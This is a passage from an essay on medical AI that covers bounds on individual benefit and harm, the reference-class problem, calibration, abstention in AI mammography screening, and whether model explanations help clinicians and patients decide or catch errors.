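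Calculating the limits within groups of similar patients and then averaging them can raise the lower limits. *Estimation of Treatment Harm Rate via Partitioning* (2025) shows how to do this, and credits the basic bounds to Gadbury and colleagues (2004). As an invented example, suppose AI lowers the interval cancer rate from 2.60 to 1.80 per 1,000 in one half of the women and raises it from 0.92 to 1.30 in the other. The overall rates are still 1.76 and 1.55, but now at least 0.40 women per 1,000 were spared an interval cancer and at least 0.19 were harmed. The upper limits do not change. Investigators could lower them this way only by identifying women who were more likely than not to have an interval cancer, and no known characteristic does that.

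### Should hidden individual effects influence the decision?

Judea Pearl and a colleague want doctors to judge treatments by the probabilities of individual benefit and harm. Dawid and Senn (2023) argue against this in their reply, *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*. In their example, 49% of patients recover with a treatment and 21% without it. These rates imply that the treatment benefits between 28% and 49% of patients and harms between 0% and 21%. If doctors cannot tell these patients apart, treating all of them produces the most recoveries, whatever the true percentages are within those ranges.

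Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, add that choosing whichever treatment harms fewer patients can produce circular preferences, with A chosen over B, B over C, and C over A. Their invented example concerns latent tuberculosis and ranks outcomes from 1 (death) to 6 (cure without side effects).

| Treatment | Outcomes |
|---|---|
| None | 1 for a sixth of patients, 4 for the others |
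| Strong antibiotics | 2 for half, 5 for half |
| Weak antibiotics | 3 for five-sixths, 6 for the others |

At least half of the patients would do better on strong antibiotics than on none, and at least half would do better on weak antibiotics than on strong ones. Yet at least two-thirds would do better on no antibiotics than on weak ones. The average rank is 3.5 for all three options, so a rule based on averages avoids this cycle.

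These are good reasons for a screening programme to choose its policy by average effects. The bounds are still useful for deciding what to investigate. AI-supported screening may harm nobody, but if it harms dozens of women in every 50,000, finding out what they have in common would let the programme give them a second reader.

### Which group does the patient belong to?

Devanesan (2023), in *The Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case*, considers a patient from a population in which 3% of people have a heart attack. She may have diabetes, smoke or be an athlete, and the risk is different in each of these groups. Deciding which group should determine her probability is called the reference-class problem. Choosing the narrowest group does not solve the problem, because there may be no data on athletes with diabetes who smoke, and their combined risk cannot be calculated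 from the separate risks alone. Stern (2010), in *The Discordance of Individual Risk Estimates and the Reference Class Problem*, points out that valid methods using different risk factors can give the same person very different risks.

Error rates raise the same problem. In MASAI's AI arm, screening found 80.5% of all cancers but 71.1% of those in extremely dense breasts. A woman with extremely dense breasts might also have an implant and attend a clinic with an unusual scanner. If each of these three features independently applied to one in ten women with cancer, probably none of the arm's 420 cancers would be in a woman with all three. An opaque model adds to the problem, because a radiologist who knows that a woman has dense breasts cannot tell whether the model's score already reflects this.

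*A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) argues that the reference-class problem is not really a problem, since people can choose a prediction method that is calibrated on the groups they care about. A method is calibrated if, for example, about 10% of the patients to whom it gives a 10% risk go on to have the outcome. Choosing a method this way is sound advice for a hospital buying software for thousands of patients, but it does not settle what to believe about one of them. *Does calibration mean what they say it means* (2024) objects that people who infer an individual's probability from calibration within certain groups assume that those are the right groups.

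If two models give different risks for many patients, a hospital can follow those patients and learn which model was less accurate. But when the models give one woman risks of 5% and 20%, her outcome will not show which was right.

### Calibration and abstention

If 5% of patients have a disease, a model that gives everyone a risk of 5% is perfectly calibrated but does not help identify who is ill. A risk estimate can also rest on very few comparable cases. *Effective Sample Size Quantifies Uncertainty in Individual Risk* describes a method by Thomassen and colleagues (2025) that expresses the uncertainty in such an estimate as an effective number of similar patients. If 100 of 1,000 similar patients had the disease, the 95% interval for the risk would run from about 8% to 12%. If 2 of 20 did, it would run from about 1% to 32%.

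Some models can abstain when their uncertainty is high and leave the decision to a person. RSNA's *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025) describes a Dutch test of this idea on 41,469 stored mammography examinations, half of them used to set the thresholds and half to test the result. The software estimated both the probability of cancer and the uncertainty of that estimate. When the uncertainty was low, the software alone decided whether to recall the woman. Otherwise, two radiologists read the images.

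The software gave high-confidence results for 38% of the examinations. Its AUC was 0.96 for these and 0.87 for the rest. The combined strategy found 6.6 cancers per 1,000 examinations, compared with 6.7 for ordinary double reading, and recalled about as many women. The software would have given a high-confidence negative result for one of the cancers that screening had originally found, in a 52-year-old woman.

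A clinician therefore had more reason to believe the confident outputs than the others, even without knowing which features had produced them. Her evidence was still about the whole group of examinations for which the software's confidence was high. Examinations of younger women with dense breasts were less likely to be in that group, so these women would gain less from this approach.

Abstention can also make a model perform worse on the cases it does answer. Lechuga López, Shamout and Rudner (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction*, tested models that identify 25 conditions in intensive care patients. One that combined health records with chest X-rays had an average AUC of 0.739 when it answered for everyone. Its AUC should have risen when it left out the cases it was least sure about, but it fell to an average of 0.705 across different levels of abstention.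 The model was often confident when it was wrong, especially about less common conditions, although its overall calibration error looked small. Giving rare diagnoses more weight in training raised the AUC with abstention from 0.705 to 0.764.

Language models seem to abstain too rarely. In *Knowing When to Abstain* (2026), researchers removed information from medical questions, and the models declined to answer in only 13% of the cases where human reviewers thought they should. A model that relies on a shortcut would probably not abstain either, because the shortcut can make it very confident.

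### Decisions that doctors and patients share

Holm accepts that validated accuracy can be enough to justify deferring to a model. The argument for requiring explanations concerns shared decisions, in which the doctor helps the patient weigh the options by her own values. Holm takes his main example from Bjerring and Busch. Their *Artificial intelligence and patient-centered decision making* describes an imaginary network, more accurate than any human expert, that ranks treatments for a poorly understood breast cancer. Its first choice for a patient called Mary is surgical removal of both breasts.

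Suppose Mary would much prefer hormone treatment. Her doctor can describe the side effects of each option and tell her how reliable the network is, but cannot say why surgery is so much more likely to succeed. Bjerring and Busch conclude that Mary lacks something she needs for an informed decision, and Holm agrees.

London's defenders can reply that doctors routinely rely on blood tests they cannot explain and prescribe drugs that nobody can fully explain. Bjerring and Busch answer that some specialist can usually explain the test. Even with an unexplained drug, they add, the doctor knows who took part in the trials and how the investigators measured the effect. But a network might combine hundreds of variables, perhaps including hair colour and holidays in Italy, in a way that makes no sense to anyone.

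The point about drugs supports the Validation View more than they acknowledge. If a model has been through a trial, the doctor has the same kind of information about it as about a drug. Gerdes, in *Human-centered AI in Healthcare*, similarly treats rigorous validation as central to providing the explainability that shared decisions need.

Mary may also be asking more about the treatments than about the network. Suppose good evidence showed that the cancer returned in 8 of every 100 women like her after surgery, and in 14 of every 100 after hormone treatment. She could then decide whether avoiding 6 recurrences in 100 was worth losing both breasts, without knowing how the network arrived at its ranking. She could not decide this from the ranking alone, or from a list of the variables that influenced it.

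She could still reasonably ask whether "women like her" included anyone with her heart condition, and whether the network had taken it into account. To answer her, the doctor would need to know at least what information the network used. Some critics of London ask for much more. According to Mattioli and Pelillo (2026), in *Scientific Explanations in Health Sciences*, Boge and Mosig think medical explanations should be testable and tied to causal hypotheses, a standard that a saliency map would not meet.

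Holm's argument has less force in screening, where software helps decide who has further tests. By the time a woman has to choose a treatment, she has a biopsy result that her doctor can explain.

### Can explanations expose a wrong output?

Explanations might also be worth having if they helped clinicians notice when a model was wrong, but they did not protect clinicians from a biased model in an experiment described in University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. In the experiment, 457 hospital clinicians assessed real cases of respiratory failure. All of them saw a model's ratings for pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease, and a random half also saw explanations.

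*Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 111 medical students. Misleading explanations made the students' diagnoses less accurate, while correct explanations did not significantly improve accuracy compared with no explanation. The students' confidence was not a reliable guide to whether their answers were right.

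Expertise seems to offer some protection against bad AI advice. DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) describes a study, published in August, in which primary care physicians and laypeople diagnosed skin conditions from images. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that a language model's explanations improved laypeople's accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and reduced it by about 21% when it was wrong. The physicians' accuracy held steady even when the AI gave a convincing rationale for bad advice. They may have resisted the error by relying on what they already knew about skin disease rather than on the explanation.

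If the laypeople's figures are percentage points, explained advice would help them on average as long as the AI was right more than 62% of the time (21/34). Explanations could then be a good policy even though they made the AI's mistakes harder to notice.

Clinicians can catch an error more easily when the output includes something they can check. With the 69-year-old woman in Germany, the software mislabelled the region it had marked, but the radiologists could still look at that region and judge it themselves.
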